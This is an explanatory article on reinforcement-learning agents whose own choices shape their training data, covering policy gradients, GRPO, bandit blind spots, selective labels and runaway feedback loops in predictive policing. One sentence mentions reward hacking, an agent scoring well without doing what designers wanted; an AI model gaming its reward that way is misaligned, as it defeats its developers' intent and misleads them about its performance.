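# Agents whose choices determine their own training data

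## What does it mean for an agent to determine its own training data?

Some AI systems learn from records of their own actions. One example is a coding agent, a language model that works on programming tasks with a few tools. Suppose a user reports that a program misreads the dates in some files. The agent can write a correction immediately from what it already knows, or it can first read the date library's documentation or run the program on one of the files and look at the output. A test suite then checks the correction. The developers later train the agent on the whole record, which consists of the task, the agent's steps, the tools' output and the test result. They do this for thousands of tasks, and the updated agent then works on the next batch.

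Each way of starting leaves a different record. If the agent answers at once, the record contains a correction and a pass or fail, but nothing about how the program behaves on the troublesome files. Reading the documentation adds a page of text, which may describe an older version of the library. Running the program adds the program's actual output. The developers chose the tasks and tests, but the agent determines its own training data in the sense that its habits determine which of these facts are available to learn from. It can do this without intending to, and without representing that it is in training.

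### Fixed data and the loop

Textbook machine learning usually starts from a setting in which the learner does not affect its training data. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis on reinforcement learning software, contrasts this setting with one in which it does. In the common supervised case, a system receives pairs of an object $x$ and a label $y$, drawn independently from a fixed process $\rho$, and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to minimize its expected error under $\rho$. The parameters affect the system's predictions but not $\rho$. For example, a classifier that mistakes every fox for a dog will keep receiving correctly labeled foxes at the same rate.

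In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions, what the agent can observe depends on its own policy as well as on its environment. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the agent's probability of each action in each situation. A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task, with the situations met, the actions taken, the observations received and the reward. Following Aslanides, with slightly different symbols, the probability of a rollout $\tau$ is a product over its steps:

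$$p_\theta(\tau)=\prod_{k}\pi_\theta(a_k\mid h_k)\;\nu(e_k\mid h_k,a_k)$$

Here $h_k$ is everything recorded before step $k$, $a_k$ is the action and $e_k$ is what the environment returned. The agent determines $\pi_\theta$ and the environment determines $\nu$. For the coding agent, the environment is the files, the documentation, the program and the tests. Because the factors multiply, a policy that gives zero probability to running the program also gives zero probability to every rollout that contains the program's output, however useful that output would have been.

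The training distribution, written $D(\theta)$, is the probability with which each kind of record appears in the data the agent learns from. In the simplest case it equals $p_\theta$. An update rule $U$ then takes the current parameters and a batch of records and produces the next parameters:

$$\theta_{n+1}=U(\theta_n,\,B_n),\qquad B_n\sim D(\theta_n)$$

Aslanides builds this data-gathering loop into his definition of an agent as a policy together with a learning algorithm that turns histories into policies.

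Suppose the coding agent answers immediately in 70 per cent of its attempts, starts with the documentation in 20 per cent and starts by running the program in 10 per cent. A round of 1,000 attempts then contains about 100 that start by running the program. If the update halves the probability of starting that way, the next round contains about 50, even though the tasks and tests are the same. If running the program had led to better results, the next round might have contained 200. The rounds differ in coverage, which is how far the data include the situations and actions the agent needs to learn about. More data cannot make up for missing coverage, because even a million attempts that all answer immediately contain no evidence about what running the program would have revealed.

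### How reward changes the policy

The usual update rules for language models belong to a family called policy-gradient methods. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models after their initial training on text, derives the basic formula. Training seeks parameters with a high expected reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}[R(\tau)]$, where $R(\tau)$ is the reward of a rollout. The direction in which to move the parameters is

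$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

To estimate the gradient, we let the current policy make a number of attempts. For each action in each attempt, we compute the small parameter change that would make that action more probable in its situation $s_t$. We multiply this change by the action's advantage $A_t$, which is how much better the action turned out than the average expected in that situation. We then add up the results over each attempt and average over attempts. Training therefore raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with negative advantage. Subtracting the average reduces the noise that comes from using a small number of attempts, without biasing the estimate.

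The policy appears twice in this formula. It appears under the expectation sign, in $\tau\sim p_\theta$, because the average is over attempts that the current policy makes. This is the data-gathering loop. It also appears after the logarithm, as the probabilities that training adjusts.

In expectation, the formula takes the loop into account, because its derivation starts from how a change in $\theta$ would change the probability of each rollout. But developers estimate that expectation from a finite batch. If the agent runs the program once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no such attempt, and therefore no direct evidence about how well running the program works. Even the exact expectation gives little weight to rare actions. Suppose a simple policy stores one adjustable score for each way of starting and converts the scores to probabilities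 with the standard softmax function. The gradient on each score is the action's probability times its advantage. An action with probability 0.7 and an advantage of 0.01 then gets a push fourteen times as strong as an action with probability 0.001 and an advantage of 0.5.

The logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum. Lambert then drops the terms for the starting situation and the environment's responses, assuming that neither depends on $\theta$. This lets developers train the agent without a mathematical model of compilers and date libraries.

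### Scoring attempts against one another

To compute an advantage, the developers need an estimate of the average. One well-known method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model, does without that network. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and the group's own average serves as the standard of comparison. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for the case in which an automatic checker awards 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise:

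$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how spread out they are.

Suppose the coding agent makes eight attempts at the date problem. In six it answers immediately, and one of these passes the tests. In one it reads the documentation and passes. In the last it runs the program, misunderstands the output and fails. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each fail about −0.58. GRPO normally gives every token (word fragment) in an attempt the same advantage, as Lambert explains. Running the program therefore gets the same −0.58 as the misreading that followed, and the agent becomes slightly less likely to run the program next time. Over many groups such accidents should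 average out, provided the agent keeps running the program often enough.

Dividing by the standard deviation is disputed. If one attempt in eight passed, it would get about +2.65, so the division favours tasks that nearly every attempt fails or nearly every attempt passes. Lambert reports a proposal to remove the division for this reason, but notes a drawback, which is that a hard task with a single success may be the one the agent should learn most from. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gives the simpler version, reward minus group average, under which a pass in the first example would count for +0.75.

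Under both versions, a group in which all eight attempts fail has no effect through the reward, because no attempt differs from the average. How often this happens depends on the agent's own choices. Suppose the agent can solve a task only if it starts by running the program. If it does so in 10 per cent of attempts, about 43 per cent of groups of eight contain no attempt that could succeed. At 5 per cent the figure is 66 per cent, and at 1 per cent it is 92 per cent. The average against which attempts are compared also changes with the policy. Once seven attempts in eight pass, each pass receives only about +0.38 and the one failure receives −2.65.

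Developers already use GRPO to train agents that use tools, so the example is close to practice. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses it to train a model that calls tools while solving mathematics problems, and a rule-based checker scores the rollouts. *DeepDiver* (2025) uses it to train an agent that searches the open web.

### How much of the data is the agent's own

On-policy data come from the current version of the agent in training, while off-policy data come from an earlier version, another agent or a person. The derivation of the policy gradient requires strictly on-policy data, but Lambert acknowledges that developers depart from this in practice. They commonly take one to four update steps on a batch before collecting a new one, so after the first step the data come from a slightly older version of the agent. Large systems also generate attempts on one set of processors while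 they update the parameters on another, and keeping the two exactly in sync would slow training badly.

The standard correction for data from an earlier version of the agent is to reweight them. If the earlier version ran the program with probability 0.10 and the current version does so with probability 0.05, each old record of that action gets a weight of one half. PPO and GRPO also stop the update for an action once its probability has moved beyond a set margin in the direction the data favour, which limits how much one batch can change the policy. Neither method adds coverage, so if the earlier version never ran the program, there are still no records of that action to learn from. Data from an hour-old version of the agent are technically off-policy, but that version behaved much as the current one does.

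Recordings of human engineers at work would be off-policy in a stronger sense, because engineers routinely run programs regardless of the agent's preference. A training set that included their sessions would therefore contain program output even if the agent had stopped looking for it.

### Selection, influence and retention

So far the agent has affected its data in one way, by choosing what to look at. There are two others, and a fuller expression for the training distribution gives each its place:

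$$D(\theta)(\tau)\;\propto\;k(\tau)\prod_k \pi_\theta(a_k\mid h_k)\;\nu(e_k\mid h_k,a_k)$$

The new factor $k(\tau)$ is the probability that the developers' pipeline keeps the record for training.

Selection works through the agent's policy, $\pi_\theta$. The coding agent reads the documentation instead of running the program, so the record contains the library's description of its date format but not the program's actual output. This choice affects which facts enter the data, but not how the program behaves.

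Influence works through the environment. It happens on a small scale in every attempt, when the agent edits a file and the tests then print something different. Developers usually throw away the working copy afterwards, so that kind of influence ends with the rollout. But suppose users accept the agent's corrections into their shared code, and the agent tends to write its own small date parser instead of using the library. Some months later, a good share of the reported date problems concern parsers the agent wrote, so its earlier actions have changed the tasks it meets. This also breaks the assumption in Lambert's derivation that the starting situation does not depend on $\theta$, and the formula has no term for this dependence. Research on performative prediction covers a closely related problem, in which using a model changes the data it is meant to predict.

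Retention works through $k(\tau)$. Suppose the pipeline drops every attempt that lasts longer than ten minutes, to save computing time. Running the program on a large file is slow, so many attempts in which the agent looked at real output never reach training. The developers wrote the rule, perhaps without considering what it would remove, but the agent's choice of action determines whether the rule applies to a given attempt.

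The distinction matters in practice because fixing one does little for the others. Developers who notice that the agent rarely runs programs could force it to do so in a tenth of its attempts, which would widen selection. But if the ten-minute rule then deletes most of those attempts, the training distribution will hardly change, and the developers could not tell why from a log of the agent's behaviour.

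### Control, behavioural and outside feedback

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper from the University of California, Berkeley, offers an older, different classification. It proposes that designers keep a running public document on what a learning system optimises and how it changes over time. To organise these reports, it separates three kinds of feedback, and its simplest example is a thermostat. The coding agent fits the same scheme.

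| Feedback | What changes | Thermostat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The next action, in response to an observation; the policy stays the same | The room cools and the furnace comes on | An error message appears and the agent opens the file it mentions |
| Behavioural | The policy, in response to recorded results | A smart thermostat adjusts how quickly it turns on the furnace | Training makes the agent more likely to open such files |
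| Exogenous ("exo-feedback") | The wider domain, in response to the system in use | Households come to expect finer control of heating, and a town's electricity demand shifts | The shared code fills up with the agent's own parsers |

Behavioural feedback is the data-gathering loop described in terms of the policy. Selection and retention are both part of it, since both change the records the policy learns from. Control feedback contributes to selection within a single rollout, because what the agent has just seen affects where it looks next, but it also occurs in a finished model whose parameters are frozen. Lasting influence on the world corresponds to exo-feedback, while temporary influence, such as an edit that changes the next test result, counts as control feedback.

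This scheme has no separate category for retention, but *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), published later the same year, includes it in a template. Under "data flow," designers must state how they collect and store data, how often they retrain, and whether data is "reweighted, filtered, or discarded." The paper's worked example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta designed to improve through feedback from the people who talk to it while avoiding learning from unhelpful or dangerous responses, so the product's design included a rule about which conversations to learn from.

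The line between control and exo-feedback depends on where the designers stop modelling. If they trained the coding agent on attempts that each covered a year in the life of a code base, the agent would encounter the spread of its own parsers within a rollout, and that spread would affect its reward. Gilbert and colleagues accept that outside effects could in principle be included this way, but doubt that it is possible in practice, since the agent would need rich enough observations and a long enough planning horizon. They seem right about the date parsers, at least, because training would have to wait a year for each reward.

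The scheme also helps distinguish neighbouring methods. Active learning involves selection with almost no influence, because the system picks which examples to have labelled, but the method assumes that asking for a label doesn't change the underlying population. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns from one batch of past data without further interaction, and Gilbert and colleagues describe it as reinforcement learning with the behavioural feedback removed. They expect it to be less prone to reward hacking, where an agent finds a way to score well without doing what the designers wanted, because the agent cannot search for loopholes. But they also expect it to be more vulnerable when the world drifts away from the old data. Ordinary supervised models acquire behavioural feedback as soon as their owners retrain them on data gathered while the models were in use, so a system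 can have this feedback even if nobody calls it reinforcement learning.

### What the loop is good for

The loop lets an agent learn from its own mistakes, so it is not in itself a fault. Recordings by skilled engineers contain the mistakes skilled engineers make, and the coding agent makes different ones. It may call a function that does not exist, or stop after the first test passes, and then reach situations that no engineer in the recordings faced. Its own rollouts contain those situations and the bad results that followed, which is a standard reason for training a system on states that it reaches itself.

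Cutting the loop does not guarantee broader data either. Gilbert and colleagues describe a hypothetical video app with a hand-written rule that shows recent videos on whichever topic the user most often watches to the end. The rule never learns or changes, and it cannot reveal that the user would enjoy a topic the app has not yet shown. A learning agent that sometimes tries other topics can discover this, at least in principle.

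The correction works better when the agent overrates an action than when it underrates one. If it overrates answering at once, it will do so often and fail the tests often, and the advantage of starting that way will fall below that of the alternatives it still tries. If it underrates running the program, it will seldom run it, so it will make few of the attempts that could raise its estimate.

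## Why can an agent's false belief survive the evidence it gathers?

A blind spot is a false estimate that persists because the agent's choices keep it from seeing the evidence against it. For example, an agent may underrate an action and stop taking it. The error can be permanent even if the agent records and averages all its results correctly.

Economists and statisticians studied this question long before anyone trained a language model. Their usual setting is the two-armed bandit, in which someone repeatedly chooses between two options and sees a result only for the option chosen. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019), a survey of the field, traces the problem to a 1933 paper by the biostatistician Thompson.

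### How an agent drops the better option

Suppose the coding agent passes the tests in half of its attempts when it answers immediately, and has done so often enough to know the figure. Starting by running the program would succeed with probability 0.6, but the agent does not know this. It begins with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures from running the program, its estimate of the success rate is

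$$\hat p=\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

As Jacko explains, we can read such a prior as observations made before the start, here one imagined success and one imagined failure. The agent runs the program whenever its estimate is at least 0.5, and otherwise answers immediately. The estimate is at least 0.5 exactly when $s\ge f$, so the agent stops running the program the first time its failures outnumber its successes. After that it gets no new results, so its estimate never changes again.

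To find how often this happens, let $h$ be the probability that the agent's lead of successes over failures ever falls to one below its present level. With probability 0.4 the next attempt fails and the lead falls at once. With probability 0.6 the attempt succeeds, and the lead then has to fall twice. Therefore

$$h=0.4+0.6\,h^2$$

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The lead grows by 0.2 per attempt on average, so a fall is not certain, and its probability is 2/3 (0.4/0.6). The agent therefore abandons the better option permanently in two cases out of three. In 40 per cent of all cases, it does so after a single attempt, with an estimate of one third.

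The opposite error corrects itself. If running the program succeeded only 40 per cent of the time, the lead would shrink by 0.2 per attempt on average. The agent would certainly give up, after five attempts on average, and would lose half a pass in total. An agent that wrongly abandons the better option loses a tenth of a pass on every later attempt.

A more optimistic start helps. If we add four imagined successes to the prior, the first estimate is 5/6 and the lead has to fall five levels before the agent gives up. The probability of that is $(2/3)^5$, or about 13 per cent. The price is that the agent now takes 25 attempts on average, instead of five, to reject an option that succeeds only 40 per cent of the time. The same reasoning gives the figures for other success rates:

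| True success rate of the second option | Abandoned for ever, uniform prior | Abandoned for ever, four imagined successes added | Average loss per later attempt, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 96% | 82% | 0.010 |
| 0.6 | 67% | 13% | 0.067 |
| 0.7 | 43% | 1.4% | 0.086 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 0.002% | 0.044 |

The agent most often gives up on a better option when it is only slightly better, and that mistake matters least. The average loss is greatest when the option is clearly better but still fails fairly often.

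A language-model agent starts with something like the imagined successes, because the text it first learned from includes many engineers' accounts of running a program and finding the fault. It also has no sharp cutoff at 0.5, so after a bad result it keeps taking the action, but somewhat less often. The calculation therefore fits such an agent best once an action is so rare that most training batches contain no example of it.

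The largest difference is that a network's estimates for different kinds of tasks are linked, so what the agent learns from running programs on sorting problems also changes how it handles date problems. This could correct a false estimate without any direct evidence, or spread one to tasks where the agent has never tested it.

### When giving up is the best plan

The agent in the calculation never accepts an immediate loss to gain information. A more far-sighted agent would sometimes run the program even when its estimate was below 0.5, because what it learned might improve its later choices. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) shows that such foresight is not always enough. A seller who does not know how demand responds to price, and who has only a few prices to choose from, can follow the best possible plan and still end up charging the wrong price forever.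 *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) treats a more general class of such problems and attributes this incomplete learning to the discounting of future rewards.

Discounting makes the total value of future improvements finite, while each further test reduces reward now. After enough failures in a row, the remaining chance that the option is better is too small to justify another test. But an option that succeeds 60 per cent of the time will sometimes fail that many times in a row. The probability of ten straight failures is about one in 10,000, and an agent that stops testing after such a run never finds out that it was unlucky.

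A false belief does not survive in every problem where the agent discounts future rewards. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) showed that an agent's beliefs converge under general conditions, but not always to the truth, and that complete learning is optimal in some cases but not others.

An agent that explores optimally does learn completely if it doesn't discount future rewards and has no last attempt. To get the highest long-run average, it could run the program on attempts 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, whatever its current estimate. The number of tests would grow without limit, but their share of all attempts would shrink toward zero, so they wouldn't lower the long-run average. Settling wrongly on 0.5 would lower it by 0.1. Both conditions matter, because an agent with a fixed number of attempts, for example, has less and less reason to test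 as the end approaches. Jacko distinguishes a school of research that puts complete learning first from two that weigh it against rewards, one with a fixed horizon and one with discounting.

Randomness can also produce complete learning despite discounting. Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2022), in *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits*, analyse a rule that chooses options at random, with probabilities that favour the more promising ones. The amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent still is. While the agent is uncertain about an option, some randomness remains, so it eventually tries that option again. They prove that the uncertainty goes to zero if rewards are bounded and trying every option infinitely often would be enough to resolve it.

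Language models also choose at random, but standard training does not tie the randomness to what remains unknown. It can make a policy more certain about an action simply because the action has been rewarded, and the next section covers this loss of variety. Rothschild's seller plans ahead, but standard training rewards only the current attempt, so an action that fails the tests gets no credit for information that would help the next version of the agent. When a language-model agent learns incompletely, we should therefore not assume that it was worthwhile to stop exploring.

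### The hot stove effect

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) named the asymmetry the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on a stove lid again, even a cold one. They argue that much of what looks like a dislike of risk or change in people and organisations could come from the ordinary habit of repeating what has worked.

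An agent can keep a false belief about an option without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024) shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that trying the option less often is enough. Suppose an option's payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Its final estimate is the average of all its samples.

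Suppose the first two samples average +1. The learner then takes ten more, which average zero in expectation, so the expected final average falls to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two samples average −1, the learner takes only one more, and the expected final average is −2/3. High and low starts are equally likely, but the later samples correct a high start much more than a low one. Over all possible starts, the expected final average is −0.141, and about 59 per cent of learners end up below the true value.

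Denrell proves that the bias has the same direction for any payoff distribution, as long as a higher first average always leads to a larger second sample. The direction is also the same for a learner that gives more weight to recent results, which is closer to how training adjusts a network's parameters slightly with each batch. A learner that sampled more after bad results would have the opposite bias.

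Learners underestimate an option more when its outcomes vary more. If the standard deviation is 5 instead of 1, the expected error in the example grows from −0.141 to −0.705. So a learner comparing a steady option with an erratic one of equal value will tend to prefer the steady one, even if it has no preference about risk. A learner can also underestimate a new method when its first attempts at it are clumsy. The coding agent may misread program output the first few times it sees any, and these early failures reduce the practice it gets. Denrell and March note that slower or less precise adaptation weakens the bias but has drawbacks.

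Better statistical methods only partly help. A learner that starts from a correct prior and applies Bayes' rule is unbiased on average across the cases the prior describes. But Denrell shows that with normally distributed payoffs and a normal prior, most such learners still end up with estimates below the prior's average, while a minority end up above it by a larger margin. Each learner already makes the best use of its data, so recalculating from the same data would not remove the problem.

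The bias disappears as the number of samples grows, which limits how far it applies to language-model training. Suppose a first batch contains 1,000 examples of an action and the next contains either 1,000 or 100 more, depending on how the first turned out. Denrell's formula then gives an expected error of only about 0.005 standard deviations. The hot stove effect is negligible for actions the agent takes very often, but it matters for actions with only a handful of examples per batch, which one bad batch can make even rarer.

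### Selective labels

In the bandit problem, an agent chooses among a few options, but agents often decide case by case instead. Suppose the coding agent sorts incoming bug reports, investigates those that look genuine and closes the rest. It finds out whether a report was genuine only if it investigates. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies outcomes of this kind, which are recorded only for the cases a decision-maker accepted or investigated. For example, judges deciding on bail know every defendant's criminal history, but they can learn whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if they release that defendant.

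Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how badly retraining on such records can go. Their Proposition 3.1 rests on a small example, which we can read as a lender deciding on loans. Of the applicants, 90 per cent have the feature $x=-1$ and 10 per cent have $x=1$. All of them would repay. The lender's model has one parameter, $\theta$, which can lie anywhere from 0 to some maximum $B$. The model predicts repayment with probability

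$$\sigma(\theta x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta x}}$$

and the lender accepts an applicant if this is at least one half. With complete data, the average prediction error, measured by the usual logarithmic loss, is

$$0.9\log(1+e^{\theta})+0.1\log(1+e^{-\theta})$$

Its slope is $\sigma(\theta)-0.1$, which is positive for every allowed $\theta$, so the loss is lowest at $\theta=0$. There the model gives everyone a probability of one half, and the lender accepts everyone. But if the lender uses any $\theta$ above zero, it accepts only applicants with $x=1$. All of them repay, so the loss on their records is $\log(1+e^{-\theta})$, which falls as $\theta$ rises. Retraining on these records therefore moves $\theta$ to $B$, the allowed value farthest from the correct value of $0$.

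If $B$ is 5, the retrained model gives the rejected 90 per cent of applicants a repayment probability of 0.7 per cent, although all of them would repay. Its loss over all applicants is about 4.5, compared with 0.69 for $\theta=0$. Its loss on the accepted applicants is 0.007, so the model looks nearly perfect to the lender. A lender that started at exactly zero would accept everyone, see complete data and stay at zero, but even a tiny positive starting value leads to $B$ in one round of retraining.

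Valdrighi and colleagues designed the example so that the lender's model would fail. The model has one parameter and cannot represent both groups repaying. A richer model might avoid this particular mistake, but it still could not determine whether the rejected group repays, because the accepted cases are equally consistent with a rejected group that always repays and one that never does. The example also includes no reaction by applicants to the lender's decisions, so selection alone is enough to cause the failure.

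How well the idea of selective labels applies to a language-model agent depends on where its training signal comes from. If a test suite grades every attempt, the agent gets a result whatever it does. Labels are selective when the agent's own decision determines whether there is a result at all, as when it closes a bug report without looking. The hard cutoff is also stricter than most language-model behaviour, since an agent whose choices are partly random will investigate a few unpromising reports. A rule such as "close every report with a score below 0.5" would restore the cutoff.

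### A worst case for the missing results

Valdrighi and colleagues propose to keep the rejected cases in the training data and assume the worst about them, within limits. For accepted cases they use the ordinary loss. For a rejected case with features $x$, they suppose that the lender knows some lower limit $l$ and upper limit $u$ on the probability of repayment. If nothing is known, these are 0 and 1. They then use

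$$\bar\ell(x,\theta)=\ell(x,0,\theta)+\log\!\left(e^{l\Delta}+e^{u\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\ell(x,1,\theta)-\ell(x,0,\theta)$$

Here $\ell(x,1,\theta)$ is the loss if the applicant repays and $\ell(x,0,\theta)$ is the loss if not. The expected loss is linear in the probability of repayment, so the worst case is always at one of the two limits. The logarithm smoothly approximates the larger of the losses at those limits, which makes the formula easier to minimise.

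If we apply this to the example above with limits of 0 and 1, which assume no knowledge about the rejected group, the total loss is lowest at $\theta\approx 0.105$ instead of $B$. The model now gives the rejected group a repayment probability of about 47 per cent, which is much less wrong than 0.7 per cent. But this is still below one half, so the lender keeps rejecting 90 per cent of the applicants. A model that is close to the right one can still make the wrong decision in most cases if those cases lie near the cutoff.

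The theoretical guarantee concerns distance between models. For a logistic model of this kind, one round of retraining on the worst-case loss differs from one round on complete data by at most

$$\frac{R}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(1-O)\,(u-l)\big]$$

where $O$ is 1 for accepted cases and 0 for rejected ones, $R$ is the largest size of an applicant's feature vector, and $\gamma$ measures how sharply curved the loss is. The gap is small if the lender rejects few people or already knows a good deal about those it rejects. Over many rounds these gaps can add up, because applicants may respond to each new model. If $\kappa$ is the largest gap in one round, the eventual distance is at most $\kappa/(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ is below 1 and measures how strongly a change in one model carries over into the next. The distance is from the performatively stable model, the one that retraining on complete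 data would leave unchanged.

Valdrighi and colleagues narrow the limits by using similar applicants whom the lender accepted earlier. They assume that the probability of repayment changes by at most $L_x$ for each unit of difference in features. Under this assumption, an applicant who closely resembles several who repaid cannot have a very low probability of repayment.

They test the method in a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds of retraining. The credit scores come from FICO data and change in response to the lender's decisions. The training objective also penalises a gap between the scores of Black and white applicants. The average distance between the upper and lower limits for rejected applicants quickly falls to about 0.1 and ends at 0.08. The final model performs about as well as one trained with every label, and is closer to it than any of the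 methods they compare. Training on accepted cases alone does worse, and combining three rounds of them barely helps.

The weak point is $L_x$, because the lender cannot learn it from accepted cases alone. In the main experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues supply the correct value, 0.15. Setting it 50 per cent too high or too low left the prediction loss at 0.336, although the distance from the stable model ranged from 0.159 to 0.282. They also estimated $L_x$ from 2,000 applicants accepted at random. The estimate was 0.287, nearly twice the true value, but using it raised the loss by only 0.001. So a fairly small random sample was enough here, but the lender had to accept some people regardless of the model.

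These results would be hard to apply to bug reports. Two reports with almost the same wording can have entirely different causes, so $L_x$ would have to be large, and the limits would move back toward 0 and 1. The guarantees also require a loss with a single lowest point and a minimum degree of curvature, which the loss of a large neural network does not have.

### Patrols that follow their own records

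In the bandit problem, the agent keeps an average result for each option. An agent that keeps a total instead can end up with a false belief even if it keeps trying every option. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study this in software that uses past crime records to decide which districts to send police to. They want each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

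The model is an urn containing balls of two colours, one colour for district A and the other for district B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, patrol that district and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The urn represents the crime records, and the proportion of each colour is the probability that the police patrol that district next.

When both districts have the same crime rate, the patrols still do not even out. Ensign and colleagues use a known result about such urns to show that the share of A balls settles at a random value, whose probabilities depend on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. Early records and early luck therefore permanently affect how patrols are divided.

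When the rates differ, the district with more crime eventually takes all the patrols. If $x$ is A's current share of the balls and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the crime rates, the probability that the next new ball belongs to A is

$$\frac{x\,\lambda_A}{x\,\lambda_A+(1-x)\,\lambda_B}$$

The correct share for A would be $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$. The extra factors $x$ and $1-x$ appear because police find more crime where they spend more time. With rates of 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, B's share of the urn converges to 1 with probability 1.

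"Eventually" can mean a very long time, however. In this example, the number of B balls grows roughly as the number of A balls to the power 1.1. If the urn starts with large and equal numbers of each, the number of A balls would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before B had 90 per cent of the urn. For districts this similar, the lasting effect of the starting records matters more in practice.

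Real starting records can be far from the truth. Ensign and colleagues compared drug-crime records from Oakland, California, with estimates of actual drug use. The district with the most recorded incidents had 609, and a randomly chosen district had 7, so the first would start with 99 per cent of the balls in the urn, compared with 61 per cent if the split followed estimated drug use. In simulations of 1,000 days, with old records gradually dropping out, the share of patrols sent to the first district moved toward 100 per cent.

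Crimes that residents report enter the records wherever the police are, so they reduce the error, but they do not remove it. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives A 46.4 per cent of the patrols in the example with rates of 10 and 11 per cent, instead of the correct 47.6. The first of the two Oakland districts receives about 66 per cent instead of 61. These errors are modest, but the calculation assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate in both districts, and Ensign and colleagues point out that actual reporting varies by area and type of crime.

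Their correction discards some discovered crimes before they are recorded. If the police go to A 90 per cent of the time, the system drops 90 per cent of the crimes discovered there and 10 per cent of those discovered in B. The chance of adding an A ball is then $x(1-x)\lambda_A$ and the chance of adding a B ball is $x(1-x)\lambda_B$, so new balls are added in proportion to the crime rates. This is a form of reweighting, and it requires no change to the prediction software.

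Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on an implementation of PredPol, a commercial system, in 300 simulated one-year runs. Without the correction, the predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct shares. Adding it made them fluctuate around the correct shares, though still quite noisily. The correction requires some patrols to continue in both districts, because a district the police never visit produces no data to keep.

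A development team could reproduce the urn by choosing next week's training tasks according to how many failures it found in each part of a code base, without dividing by the number of attempts there. The parallel with the policy gradient is looser. Frequent actions do get a stronger push, as busy districts get more balls, but if two actions are equally good, the expected push on each is zero. Sending every patrol to the district with slightly more crime also defeats the purpose of Ensign and colleagues' system, whereas a coding agent that settles on the slightly better action has done what its developers wanted.

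### When estimates depend on other estimates

The agent in the two-option calculation always corrects an overrated option, because it compares its estimate with an actual result. Many deep reinforcement learning methods work differently. In Q-learning, a network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Training moves this estimate toward

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

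where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. The second term is the network's own estimate, so the target can contain the same error that training is meant to remove.

*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) shows that Q-learning can lack "corrective feedback", the correction an agent normally gets by trying what it overrates. Suppose an agent overrates opening a log file because it overrates what it can do after reading the log. Each time it opens the file, the training target includes its inflated estimate of the next step, so its estimate of opening the file barely falls. Training has to correct the estimates for later steps first, and the agent may rarely reach those steps. Because one network holds all the estimates, fitting common situations can also make the estimates for rare ones worse.

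Their method, also called DisCor, trains a second network to estimate the error in each record's target. It gives less weight to records with unreliable targets, so training relies mostly on targets that are already fairly accurate. Kumar and colleagues report substantial improvements over standard training, particularly when one agent learns several tasks at once and when the rewards are noisy. Like other kinds of reweighting, the method does not add records of situations or actions missing from the data.

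How much of this applies to a language-model agent depends on how its developers compute advantages. GRPO compares actual test results, so the real failures of an overrated way of starting still affect its advantages. With PPO, developers often use the predicted averages in place of part of the future reward. An error in those predictions can then affect the advantages of earlier steps, but the calculation also includes the final test result, which limits how long the error can last.

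## Does training on its own attempts narrow what an agent tries?

It often does. When developers train a language model on its own attempts and reward the correct ones, the model usually becomes more certain of its choices, and most of this change happens early in training. But the narrowing depends on which actions receive higher rewards. If a rare action is better than the common ones, the same kind of update makes the agent's behaviour more varied, at least for a while.

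### Why entropy usually falls

Policy entropy is a number for how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible actions. In a given situation it is

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

Entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. Suppose the coding agent answers immediately with probability 0.7, starts with the documentation with probability 0.2 and starts by running the program with probability 0.1. The entropy is then about 0.80, compared with a maximum of about 1.10 for three actions.

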